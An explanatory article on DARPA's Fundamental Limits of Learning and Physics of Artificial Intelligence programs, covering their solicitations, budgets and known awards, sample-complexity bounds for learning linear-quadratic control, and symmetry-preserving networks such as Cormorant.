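# DARPA's Fundamental Limits of Learning and Physics of Artificial Intelligence efforts

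## What DARPA asked for, and what is known of the awards

Fundamental Limits of Learning (Fun LoL) and Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI) were two machine learning research efforts of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA had about $3.5 billion to spend in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*. Its program managers pick a problem and pay universities and companies to work on it, since the agency has no laboratories of its own. Both efforts belonged to its Defense Sciences Office, which looks across science and engineering for risky ideas that could bring large benefits.

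DARPA opened Fun LoL in 2016 to look for mathematical limits on what any machine learning method can achieve, and PAI in 2018 to look for ways to build physical laws and other existing knowledge into learning systems. It now marks both as complete on its program pages, *FunLoL* and *PAI*.

### Four terms

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples, called training data, and a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function until it fits them, instead of writing out the rules for a task. For a system that recognizes vehicles in radar images, the training data might be ten thousand images, each labeled with the name of the vehicle in it.

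A neural network is one kind of adjustable function, *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input (the brightness of every pixel, say) and *w* is a long list of numbers called weights. The network computes its output in layers, and a deep network has many of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple curve. Training starts from arbitrary weights. A computer compares *f*(*x*, *w*) with the right answer on the training data, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

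A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples, so a small error on them is not enough. The trained system must also generalize, which means performing well on cases that were not in its training data. New cases may resemble the old ones (more radar images from the same sensor) or differ from them systematically (images from another sensor, or in snow). The second kind is usually much harder.

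Prior knowledge is what people know about a problem before they see any training data. Suppose a network has to predict the swing of a pendulum from twenty noisy measurements. Infinitely many curves pass close to the twenty points, and most of them are absurd between the points and beyond the last one. Someone who knows Newton's laws can rule out nearly all of those curves without taking another measurement. Prior knowledge hardly matters when data are plentiful, because the data alone are enough to rule out the absurd curves. Military data are often scarce, and both efforts started from that difficulty.

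### Fun LoL: a request for ideas

DARPA announced Fun LoL in May 2016 with a request for information, which agencies use to gather ideas from researchers before deciding what to fund. Responses were due on 7 June. Reza Ghanadan was the program manager. The announcement, *Fun LoL to Teach Machines How to Learn More Efficiently* (2016), appeared a few months after a computer program beat a human champion at the board game Go.

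Ghanadan used Go to illustrate the problem. The winning program had trained on about 30 million moves. Ghanadan argued that if a few rules changed slightly, the programmers would have to start again with a new data set of similar size, because the program could not carry over what it had learned. Nobody knew whether it had needed 30 million moves. There was no general theoretical way to calculate how many examples a task requires, or how far a given method falls short of the best possible one.

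For a company with millions of users this is an expense. DARPA considered it more pressing for the Department of Defense, whose specialized systems usually lack large training sets and cannot rely on long trial and error. An adversary can also change its behaviour, so a system must adapt quickly using what it has already learned. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, had said more broadly in a talk at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016 that AI was very valuable for military applications but "still quite fundamentally limited", according to Route Fifty's *DARPA wants to teach machines how to learn* (2016).

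DARPA asked researchers to propose a general mathematical framework for measuring learning, and then to apply it to existing methods to find out what those methods can do. Ghanadan wanted a yardstick for learning similar to Shannon's theorem, which gives the maximum rate at which a communications channel can carry information almost without error. Engineers could measure any real radio link against that rate. On its later program page, DARPA described the aim more practically, as developing methods for evaluating the design of a learning system and producing designs with verifiable properties. It also hoped to learn which tasks suit machines.

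A request for information does not commit DARPA to spending money. DARPA must have made awards afterwards, since researchers thank the program in their papers, but the terms of those awards are not known.

### PAI: a call with a price on it

PAI is better documented. The Defense Sciences Office issued a call for proposals, *The Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI)*, on 6 July 2018 and closed it on 6 August. Its premise was that commercial AI was advancing rapidly, but the Department of Defense had not managed to use it in the applications that would change the most.

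DARPA gave several reasons. Military users demand a level of trust, safety and guaranteed performance that machine learning could not offer. Deep networks had done poorly at predicting complex physical systems that change over time, where a useful model has to capture causes as well as correlations. They also performed poorly on sparse, noisy or incomplete data. An opponent could fool image recognition with deliberately altered inputs, which DARPA called adversarial spoofing. A battlefield, unlike a game such as Go, has hidden states and no fixed rules. It was also hard to establish the limits of an AI system's performance, or even to know which questions one could sensibly ask of it.

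The last complaint is Fun LoL's question again, two years on. The remedy was new. DARPA's hypothesis was that builders could overcome many of these failings, above all in problems governed by physics, by "baking in" physics from the outset. It used the word physics loosely. Conservation laws and symmetries counted, and so did statistical models, logical inference, topology and even the grammar of a language. DARPA set three objectives for each team:

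1. Build a prototype that makes the best use of observations, experiments, simulated data and prior knowledge together. DARPA preferred reusable parts that would not need retraining for every new question.
2. Demonstrate the prototype on a problem relevant to defence, with real or simulated data. Its examples included the control of nonlinear systems, the processing of satellite or radar images, and scientific discovery by people and machines together.
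3. State the prototype's performance limits: its accuracy, its generalization beyond the training set, its robustness to noise and spoofing, and the data and computing it needs. Teams also had to compare it in numbers with current practice.

The third objective is much more modest than Fun LoL's goal. A Fun LoL limit had to hold for every possible learning method, so establishing one required a proof. A PAI team had to describe the limits of what one system could do, and could do much of that by experiment.

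DARPA told applicants that it thought conventional deep learning was unlikely to reach the program's broad goals by itself. This included convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and recurrent networks, then a standard design for sequences. Applicants could still use deep networks as one component among several, and DARPA encouraged hybrids, such as networks with a physical model at their core or a symmetry fixed in their structure. The awards below include proposals of both kinds.

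DARPA limited each award to $1,000,000. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants AI with baked-in physics knowledge* misreported this as the total for the whole 18-month program, while Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues disruption opportunity for new AI concepts* reproduced the call's wording.

### Which contract vehicle

Both efforts began before AI Exploration, DARPA's fast-track scheme for small AI projects, so they were not part of it. People often group them with it anyway. DARPA published its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), numbered DARPA-PA-18-02, on 20 July 2018, when Fun LoL was two years old and PAI had been open to proposals for two weeks.

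PAI came under an older scheme, *Disruptioneering* (2017). The Defense Sciences Office launched it in August 2017 because its ordinary programs could take six months or longer to get from a proposal to a signed contract, while a program manager stays at DARPA for only three to five years. The scheme cut the technical part of a proposal to eight pages and aimed to go from an idea to a contract in under 90 days. In February 2018 the office issued a standing announcement for the scheme, the *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering (Defense Sciences Office)* (2018). The PAI call cites its number, DARPA-PA-18-01.

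The confusion is understandable, because AI Exploration is a copy. In *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), DARPA described it as an agency-wide program based on Disruptioneering. The terms are close:

| | Disruptioneering (DARPA-PA-18-01) | AI Exploration (DARPA-PA-18-02) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | 20 February 2018 | 20 July 2018 |
| Who may use it | Defense Sciences Office | All of DARPA |
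| Subject | Any field of interest to the office | "Third wave" AI |
| Target time to award | Under 90 days | Within 90 days |
| First phase | 3 to 6 months (2017 launch terms) | About 3 to 9 months |
| Second phase | 12 to 15 months (2017 launch terms) | About 9 to 15 months; 18 months at most for both phases |
| Money | $5 million or less per program (2017 launch terms); $1,000,000 per award in the PAI call | $1,000,000 per award, including any share the recipient pays |
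| Type of agreement | Other Transaction in the PAI call | Other Transaction only |

DARPA uses "third wave" for systems that can adapt to context and explain what they model, following a first wave of hand-written rules and a second wave of statistical learning. It also used the phrase for PAI. An Other Transaction is an agreement outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs ordinary government contracts. Under AI Exploration, DARPA pays a team fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones and may stop after the first phase, a feasibility study. Disruptioneering, similarly, would proceed to a second phase only if the first justified it.

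This is also clear from the numbering, since a true AI Exploration topic from the same autumn, *Artificial Intelligence Research Associate (AIRA)* (2018), is numbered DARPA-PA-18-02-02. Disruptioneering has outlasted PAI by years, and the Defense Sciences Office issued a new *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025) in September 2025.

### Following the money

There is no public figure for the total cost of either effort. When it launched Disruptioneering, the office planned to spend $5 million or less per program. If it kept to that plan for PAI, it could have funded five awards at the maximum size, or a larger number of smaller ones.

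DARPA's yearly budget books, which are requests to Congress with figures for three fiscal years, add some detail (a US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the year before). The *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) and its 2018 edition describe work that looks very much like Fun LoL under "Advanced Tools for Modeling and Simulation", a budget line in Math and Computer Sciences, though neither names Fun LoL there. For fiscal 2017 DARPA planned to formulate mathematical frameworks for "general machine learning problems and associated limits". For fiscal 2018 it planned to analyze the limits for several current problems and to assess the best existing methods against them. These plans match the two parts of the 2016 request, in the same order, so it is fairly safe to infer that this line paid for Fun LoL.

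The line's totals, in millions of dollars, changed from one book to the next:

| Fiscal year | 2017 book | 2018 book | 2019 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.678 | | |
| 2017 | 12.376 | 12.346 | |
| 2018 | 10.000 | 13.466 | 13.466 |
| 2019 | | 18.280 | 14.200 |
| 2020 | | | 15.400 |

These sums are for a whole budget line, and Fun LoL's share may have been small. The line also covered design software for new materials, analog computers for simulating nonlinear systems, and the visualization of very large data sets. Work on the limits of learning is one of the five plans for fiscal 2017 and is missing from the plans for fiscal 2019 in the 2018 edition.

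The Math and Computer Sciences pages of the 2019 edition do not mention PAI, but they contain two likely traces of it. One is again in the modeling line, where the plans for fiscal 2019 include measuring the performance of "physics-based architectures, algorithms, and approaches" against the best alternatives. PAI's teams would have been working that year, and the call required this kind of comparison.

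The other trace is a fiscal 2020 budget line, "Foundational Artificial Intelligence (AI) Science", for which DARPA requested $16.5 million. Its first plan is for AI designs that would make "optimal use of both observational and experimental data", a phrase taken directly from PAI's first objective, along with simulations and existing human knowledge. But DARPA listed the line as a new start, more than a year after the PAI call, and it also covered automated chemistry and a framework for the performance limits of AI systems. The line could be a continuation of PAI or a successor to it, or DARPA may simply have reused the wording, so the $16.5 million can't be used to estimate what PAI cost.

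Fun LoL's question also appears in the same book under Learning with Less Labels, a program to reduce the amount of hand-labelled training data a system needs. One of its stated purposes was "formally deriving the limits of machine learning and adaptation". DARPA budgeted $6.25 million for the program in fiscal 2019 and requested $14.5 million for fiscal 2020.

### Who received awards

DARPA's program pages don't list recipients, and no official list of awards for either effort is known. The table therefore relies on what recipients say in their papers' acknowledgements or on their websites. It omits researchers who thank DARPA without naming the program or its announcement number, because the agency was funding much other machine learning research at the time.

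| Recipient | Effort | Award number | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Recht | Fun LoL | Not given | Learning to control linear systems |
| The developers of Cormorant | PAI | HR0011837139 | A neural network for molecules with rotational symmetry built in |
| Wang, Teng and Perdikaris | PAI | HR00111890034 | The training of physics-informed neural networks |
| A team including SC Solutions | PAI, Phase I | Not given | Prediction and control of nonlinear systems |

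The award number printed in Cormorant is one character shorter than the other, so a digit may have been omitted. The papers call these awards grants, although the PAI solicitation offered only Other Transactions.

The engineering firm SC Solutions is the only recipient here that describes its proposal. Its team planned to train deep networks to predict the state of a changing physical system from live measurements, with the known equations limiting the answers the networks could give. The trained networks would then work with a control algorithm in a feedback loop. The firm reports winning only Phase I funding and does not name its partners, so its team could overlap with one of the other two PAI recipients in the table.

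## What a limit on learning is, and what Fun LoL's researchers proved

DARPA built Fun LoL around one broad question, quoted in GCN (2016), a trade publication on government technology: "What are the fundamental limitations inherent in machine learning systems?" The October 2016 version of DARPA's program page, *Fundamental Limits of Learning*, refers to limits "across existing and new machine learning paradigms". A fundamental limit therefore holds for any learning method, including methods not yet invented.

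A small puzzle shows what it takes to establish a limit on learning. One of 20 switches controls a lamp, and a learner has to find out which. In each trial, the learner sets all 20 switches however it likes and looks at the lamp. Five trials are enough. The learner numbers the switches from 1 to 20 and writes each number with five binary digits. In the first trial it turns on only the switches whose first digit is 1, in the second only those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Reading on as 1 and off as 0, the lamp's five states give the binary number of the switch that controls it.

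This argument gives an upper bound, a proof that a particular method needs no more than a given number of examples. It doesn't rule out a cleverer method that needs fewer. Ruling that out takes a lower bound, a proof that every method needs at least a given number. Each trial has two possible outcomes, so four trials have at most 16 combined outcomes, too few to tell 20 switches apart, and every method therefore needs at least five trials. The upper and lower bounds are equal, so five is the fundamental limit for this puzzle. It is also the puzzle's sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

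A measured trend is much weaker evidence. If people attempting the puzzle averaged nine trials one year and eight the next, those figures might help forecast the following year's average, but they would prove nothing about what is possible.

### Shannon's theorem, and why learning is harder

Shannon's theorem, DARPA's model for the program, has the same two parts. A channel that carries zeros and ones and flips 11% of them at random has a capacity of about half a bit of message for every bit sent. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that at any rate below capacity, some code gets messages through with as few errors as one likes if the blocks of data are long enough, and that no code can do this above capacity. Engineers then spent decades designing codes that came closer to capacity, knowing how much improvement was still possible.

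DARPA wanted to be able to do this for learning. It asked how many examples a task requires and how far a method is from the limit. It also asked how size, accuracy and processing power trade off, how badly noise and errors in the training data affect learning, and how much a learner can gain from the statistical structure of whatever generates the data.

That statistical structure makes the analogy difficult. An engineer can measure how noisy a radio link is before designing a code for it, but in learning the source of the data is unknown. A theorist therefore has to decide in advance which sources to allow, and the limit depends heavily on that choice. Five trials solve the switch puzzle only because the learner knows that a single switch controls the lamp. If the lamp could respond to the 20 switches in any way, seeing a million of the 1,048,576 possible settings would give no information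 about the other 48,576. Without that prior knowledge, the limit rises from five examples to more than a million.

Learning theory has had a general result of this kind since the 1980s. Leslie Valiant called a class of rules learnable if a finite number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule that is nearly right. Blumer and colleagues then showed that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite (recounted in Zhao 2026, *Why Code, Why Now*). The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it.

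So part of the framework that DARPA wanted already existed. It helped little with deep networks, because it assumes the worst possible source of data. A large network can fit arbitrary labels on an enormous number of inputs, so under this theory it needs a huge training set. In practice, such networks often generalize well from far fewer examples.

Learning is also limited by computing power, and this limit can be very far from the limit set by data. Zhao gives the example of cryptographic functions, which are easy to compute but unlearnable from examples. The examples may contain enough information to identify the secret key, but no practical computation can extract it.

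### The 30 million moves

In Go, for example, DARPA had wondered whether the winning program needed its 30 million training moves. Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind partly answered this in October 2017 with *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any human games. It started with random play, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

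The number of human moves required is therefore zero, which is a real but trivial limit, since no method can use fewer. It is a much weaker statement about data in general, because AlphaGo Zero generated around a billion moves, at about 200 a game, or some thirty times DARPA's 30 million. It could generate them because the rules of Go are completely known and applying them takes almost no computation, but nobody can produce radar images of an enemy's new vehicle that way.

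DeepMind did not show that 4.9 million games were necessary. In principle, no games are needed, because a computer with unlimited time could work out perfect play from the rules alone. Go is hard because of the computation required, and nobody has proved a useful lower bound on how much computation a program needs to beat a champion.

### Learning to control an unknown system

Benjamin Recht's group at Berkeley chose a problem simple enough to prove results about. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) lists Fun LoL among Recht's sources of funding. The group wanted a baseline for how well a learned controller can run a physical system, given a fixed amount of data. They noted that even upper bounds were very rare in control.

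The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control engineering. A system has a state *x*, a list of *n* numbers such as the temperatures of several machines. At each time step a controller chooses an input *u*, a list of *p* numbers such as fan speeds, and the state changes:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A* *x*(*t*) + *B* *u*(*t*) + noise

*A* and *B* are matrices, or tables of fixed numbers. *A* describes how the state evolves by itself, and *B* describes how the inputs change it. The cost at each step is a quadratic function of the state and the input, so large deviations and large inputs both raise it sharply. The aim is to minimize the average cost over the long run. An engineer who knows *A* and *B* can calculate the best controller exactly, and it multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix *K*.

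Dean and colleagues assumed that the engineer doesn't know *A* and *B*, but can run *N* separate trials and record what happens. Their method has four steps:

1. Excite the system. Start each trial with the state at zero and apply random inputs.
2. Estimate *A* and *B* by least squares, which means choosing the matrices whose predictions of the next state have the smallest total squared error.
3. Bound the error. Find two distances within which the true *A* and *B* very probably lie. These can come from a theorem or from a bootstrap, in which a computer simulates many new data sets from the estimated system, repeats the estimate on each, and records how much the results scatter.
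4. Design a controller that keeps every system within those distances stable, while making a guaranteed ceiling on its cost as low as possible.

For the third step they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in *B* is at most

16 (σ_w / σ_u) √( (*n* + 2*p*) log(36/δ) / *N* )

where σ_w is the size of the noise and σ_u the size of the random inputs. The bound for *A* has the same form, with an extra factor for how hard it is to excite the system's most sluggish pattern of motion. The dependence on dimension looks as good as possible. *A* and *B* contain *n*(*n* + *p*) unknown numbers and each measurement supplies *n*, so about *n* + *p* measurements are necessary just to have as many equations as unknowns.

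For the fourth step they proved that the excess cost is at most proportional to the errors in *A* and *B*, provided that those errors are small enough. Together, the two results give

(cost − best cost) / best cost ≤ *C* √( (*n* + *p*) log(1/δ) / *N* )

for large enough *N*. The factor *C* depends on the system, in a slightly odd way. A heavily damped system is easy to control but hard to estimate, because it smothers the test inputs. An unstable one is easy to estimate but hard to control. The guarantee is best for systems somewhere in between.

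Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system of three weakly linked quantities, each of which grows by about 1% a step if left alone. Each trial lasted six steps, and they repeated the whole experiment 100 times. They compared the method with a shortcut, which treats the estimates as exact and calculates the best controller from them. With 60 trials, the shortcut produced a stable system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions, and an engineer would have had no warning of the failures. The robust design in step four has no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the engineer knows to collect more data. But when the shortcut did produce a stable system, it often performed better than the robust design.

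The theorem's error bound is far too loose to use directly on this example. At 95% confidence, the theorem applies only from about 120 trials upward, and at 120 trials the bound on the error in *B* is about 11, while the true size of *B* is 1. Dean and colleagues knew that the constants in such theorems rarely match practice, and used the bootstrap in their experiment, which gave error estimates about twice the true errors. The theorem is also for a version of the method that wastes data by using only the last step of each trial, which keeps the data points independent and the proof manageable.

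### Learning without a model

Many reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error from costs or rewards, never estimate *A* and *B*. Tu and Recht (2017), in *Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyzed a building block of these model-free methods. Least-squares temporal difference learning estimates the value function of a fixed controller, which is the expected total future cost from each state, with later costs counting for less. A state's value should equal its immediate cost plus the discounted value of the next state. The method finds the value function that best fits this relation over a long record of states and costs.

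Tu and Recht proved that about *n*²/ε² time steps are enough to estimate the value function to within a relative error of ε. Dean and colleagues' bound shows that about *n*/ε² trials are enough to design a whole controller with a relative excess cost of ε. For a system with 100 state variables, the two numbers differ by a factor of 100, ignoring factors specific to the system. This gap is plausible because the value function here has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 unknown coefficients, or 5,050 for 100 state variables, and each time step supplies one new cost.

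Tu and Recht also ran a model-free method on the three-variable system. After 3,000 time steps, the method performed about as well as the shortcut controller did after 250.

A gap between two upper bounds does not prove that one method is worse, because a better proof might close it. Tu and Recht later proved in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019) that, for very large data sets, temporal difference learning needs more data than a method that estimates the model first, and on some systems at least *n* times as much.

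### Are these limits?

The main results of 2017 are upper bounds rather than limits, and Dean and colleagues wrote of the regulator problem that "we know of no lower bounds". Two years later, Mania, Tu and Recht showed that this upper bound was well above the limit. In *Certainty Equivalence Is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019), they analyzed the shortcut again and proved that, once the estimates are good enough, its excess cost shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*. The cost is nearly flat around its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small error in the matrices adds a cost proportional to the square of that error. Since the error shrinks as 1/√*N*, the added cost shrinks as 1/*N*.

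Four times the data halves the excess cost at the slower rate and quarters it at the faster one. Starting from an excess of 20%:

| Number of trials | Excess cost, 1/√*N* rate | Excess cost, 1/*N* rate |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 20% | 20% |
| 4*N* | 10% | 5% |
| 16*N* | 5% | 1.25% |
| 64*N* | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The method that looked risky in 2017 is very efficient when there is plenty of data, but the robust design is still useful when data are scarce because it tolerates larger errors.

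Lower bounds came soon afterwards. In *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR*, Simchowitz and Foster (2020) considered a controller that learns while running the system, so its experiments count towards its total cost. They proved that over *T* steps every method must, on some systems, incur a total extra cost of order √(*p*²*nT*). The shortcut with a little random input added achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds therefore meet, as they do in the switch puzzle, which gives one class of problems a fundamental limit of the kind DARPA wanted.

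*The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Lee, Ziemann and colleagues, 2023) returns to the 2017 setting, in which data are collected in advance. Its lower bound on the excess cost also shrinks as 1/*N*, so the faster rate cannot be improved. The paper also identifies classes of systems for which the data needed grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The factor *C* in the 2017 bound can therefore matter much more than *n* + *p*.

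Model-free methods adjust a controller directly from observed costs, and the upper bounds on how many evaluations they need are still falling. An early analysis required about 1/ε⁴ evaluations to bring the excess cost down to ε, and a later one required about 1/ε². *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2024) reduced this to about 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these rates mean 100 million, 10,000 and 100 evaluations. Other researchers had already reached 1/ε, but only by testing two controllers from an identical starting state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with real equipment.

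These methods must start from a controller that already keeps the system stable. Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2025) removed that requirement in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability*. Their result is another upper bound, at about 1/ε² evaluations. Here ε measures the distance from the best controller, not the excess cost, so the rate is closer to earlier ones than it looks. They also found a calculation error in an earlier analysis that had hidden how its errors grew exponentially with the length of the planning horizon.

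### Where the larger question stands

Nobody has found an equivalent of Shannon's theorem for learning in general. Theorists know a good deal about the limits for linear systems with quadratic costs, but they can't calculate how many radar images the best possible method would need to recognize a vehicle.

The developers of large AI models rely on scaling laws instead. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of small training runs and extend to predict a larger model's performance from its data and computing power. The curve is a measured trend, and its predictions can be wrong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a model would score on a set of school mathematics problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The large model solved 25.9% of the problems, but a standard scaling law's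 prediction was 13 percentage points too low. Most of the small models scored close to zero, so there was hardly any trend to extend. When the researchers gave the models graded hints, so that even the small ones solved some problems, the prediction came within 3 points of the large model's score.

Scaling laws are usually more reliable for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, but a trend in loss can also change. If developers found a much better training method, loss could fall faster than a curve fitted to earlier models would predict, without violating any theorem. Loss does have a real floor, because no predictor can on average do better than the entropy of the text, Shannon's measure of its inherent unpredictability. Nobody knows where that floor is for human writing or computer code.

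Zhao proposes sorting tasks into five levels by the feedback they provide, from none to immediate and certain verification, as when a compiler checks the types in a program. This may help predict where progress will be steady, but it doesn't give the number of examples a task requires.

DARPA has taken up the question again in at least two programs. It launched one of them, Learning with Less Labels, with the goal of cutting the labeled data needed to build a model from scratch by a factor of a million, and the data needed to adapt an existing model from millions of labeled examples to about 100 (DARPA, *Reducing the Data Demands of Smart Machines*, 2018). The search for theoretical limits was a separate part of the program, so DARPA chose the million-fold target before anyone had worked out whether the limits allowed it.

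DARPA opened Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) in 2024 to replace ad hoc testing with mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do. This goal is closer to PAI's third objective than to Fun LoL's question.

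## Building a physical symmetry into a network

The strictest way to build physics into a learning system is to design it so that it cannot violate a known law, whatever values its weights take. Symmetries, which DARPA listed in the PAI call, are well suited to this approach.

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the relevant properties of a system unchanged. If a molecule in empty space rotates, its energy stays the same. The forces on its atoms keep their strength but turn with the molecule. Both facts follow one rule, which Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, explain in detail:

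*f*(*Rx*) = *D*(*R*) *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of atomic positions, *R* is a rotation and *f* is the function the network computes. *D*(*R*) is a matrix that gives the matching change in the output. A function that obeys this rule for every rotation is called equivariant. For forces, *D*(*R*) rotates each force by *R*. For the energy, *D*(*R*) is 1, so the output does not change, a special case called invariance.

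Ordinary networks are not equivariant. Many of them apply a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying this function to the vector (1, 1) and then rotating the result by a half-turn gives (−1, −1), but rotating first and then applying the function gives (0, 0). An equivariant function would give the same result in either order.

The usual remedy is data augmentation, training the network on many rotated copies of each example until it approximately learns the symmetry. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, roughly estimated how many copies a model of atomic forces needs. They considered an atom 4 ångströms from the center of its neighborhood (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter) and assumed that moving it 0.1 ångströms could change the energy noticeably. The surface of a sphere of that radius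 has room for about 20,000 patches 0.1 ångströms across, so the network needs about 20,000 orientations of each example. An equivariant network needs only one, because whatever it learns from an example automatically applies to every rotated copy, so it should have a lower sample complexity.

### How Cormorant works

PAI supported an early network of this kind, *Cormorant* (Anderson, Hy and Kondor, 2019), which was designed to predict the energies and other properties of molecules. Chemists usually calculate these with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics that becomes very slow beyond a few hundred atoms. Cormorant is trained on the results of such calculations and then used in their place.

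Each neuron, or unit of the network, stands for an atom or a pair of atoms. For a molecule with *N* atoms, every layer has *N* atom neurons and *N*² pair neurons. The network receives the chemical element of each atom and the positions of the atoms relative to each other, so moving the whole molecule does not change this input.

The values that an atom neuron holds, its activations, are spherical tensors. A spherical tensor of order ℓ is a list of 2ℓ + 1 numbers that changes in a known way under rotation. Order 0 is a single number that rotation doesn't change, like an energy. Order 1 is an arrow with three components. Higher orders describe more complicated shapes, such as the distribution of electric charge around a group of atoms. Cormorant uses orders 0 to 3, with 16 tensors of each, so every atom neuron holds 256 complex numbers.

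The network then has to combine these tensors without spoiling the symmetry. Multiplying every component of one arrow by every component of another gives nine numbers. They can be rearranged into three groups: one number (the dot product), three numbers (the cross product) and five numbers that form a tensor of order 2. A rotation mixes the numbers within each group but never mixes the groups. The Clebsch-Gordan product does this sorting for tensors of any order, with fixed coefficients that physicists worked out for quantum mechanics. In outline, a layer updates atom *i* as follows:

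new *F*ᵢ = [ *F*ᵢ , *F*ᵢ ⊗ *F*ᵢ , Σⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ ⊗ *F*ⱼ ] · *W*

*F*ᵢ holds the atom's tensors and ⊗ is the Clebsch-Gordan product. *G*ᵢⱼ describes the direction from one atom to the other, multiplied by learned functions of their distance. The sum collects information from the other atoms.

*W* contains the learnable weights. They can mix different tensors of the same order, but they act the same way on all the components of a tensor, so rotating before mixing gives the same result as rotating after. After four layers, the network extracts only quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, adds them up over the atoms and computes its prediction from the total. The predicted energy therefore doesn't depend on the molecule's orientation, whatever the weights are.

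### What the tests showed

Anderson and colleagues used two standard datasets. MD-17 contains simulated movements of eight small molecules, and the task is to predict the energy of each arrangement of the atoms. Cormorant had the lowest average error on all eight, often by a wide margin:

| Molecule | Cormorant's error (kcal/mol) | Best other method's error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.098 | 0.120 (SchNet) |
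| Benzene | 0.023 | 0.040 (DTNN) |
| Ethanol | 0.027 | 0.050 (SchNet) |
| Malonaldehyde | 0.041 | 0.080 (SchNet) |
| Naphthalene | 0.029 | 0.095 (DeepMD) |
| Salicylic acid | 0.066 | 0.100 (SchNet) |
| Toluene | 0.034 | 0.085 (DeepMD) |
| Uracil | 0.023 | 0.085 (DeepMD) |

Cormorant had mixed results on QM9, a set of about 134,000 small organic molecules with twelve properties to predict. The other methods were a message-passing network, a wavelet method and SchNet. Cormorant had the lowest average error on four properties, including polarizability (0.085 against 0.092 for the next best) and heat capacity (0.026 against 0.033). On two more, the difference from the best method was within the variation between Cormorant's training runs. On five of the other six, its error was 11% to 57% above the best. On the sixth, the spatial extent of the electron cloud, its error was 13 times SchNet's (0.961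 against 0.073).

These tests provide little evidence about the value of symmetry itself, because SchNet's energies are also invariant. It works from the distances between atoms, which rotation does not change. Cormorant's advantage on MD-17 is better evidence for keeping information about direction inside the network. Data were not scarce either, with 50,000 training examples for each MD-17 molecule.

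A contest on the website Kaggle in the summer of 2019 did include models without the symmetry. *A community-powered search of machine learning strategy space* (Bratholm, Gerrard and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Anderson and Kondor, describes how 2,700 teams tried to predict a magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in the QM9 molecules. The winning model had rotational invariance, but the models in second and third place did not. The teams' methods also differed in many other ways. They had roughly 87,000 molecules to train on, and with that much data a model could place near the top without built-in symmetry.

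### When built-in symmetry should help

The argument for building in a symmetry has three premises:

1. The symmetry is exact.
2. Training data are scarce.
3. The constraint does not make the network much harder to train.

Rotational symmetry is not exact for a molecule in an electric field. If the molecule has a positive and a negative end, its energy depends on its orientation, by an amount −μ*E* cos θ, where μ is the strength of the molecule's dipole, *E* is the strength of the field and θ is the angle between the dipole and the field. An ordinary network could learn this dependence, but an invariant network given only the atomic positions predicts the same energy for every θ. Its error can be as large as μ*E*, and more data will not reduce it.

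When a field breaks the symmetry, designers can often restore it by making the field another input, which rotates with everything else. This is harder when nobody knows exactly what breaks the symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, give noise and the rounding of data onto a grid as examples, and note that exact equivariance is too restrictive in such cases.

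Scarce data are a weaker reason to build in a symmetry than they seem, because rotated copies of the data are very easy to make. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a plain transformer, the design behind most language models, with an equivariant one at predicting the motion of colliding rigid objects. The equivariant network was far better on small training sets, but the plain one did just as well when it was trained on newly transformed copies in each of thousands of passes through the data.

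A plain transformer may also need fewer copies than the estimated 20,000. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained one to classify three-dimensional shapes using 16 rotated copies of each. A transformer calculates a score for each pair of points that determines how strongly one influences the other, and in the trained network these scores hardly changed when the shape rotated. However, classifying shapes requires much less precision than predicting forces.

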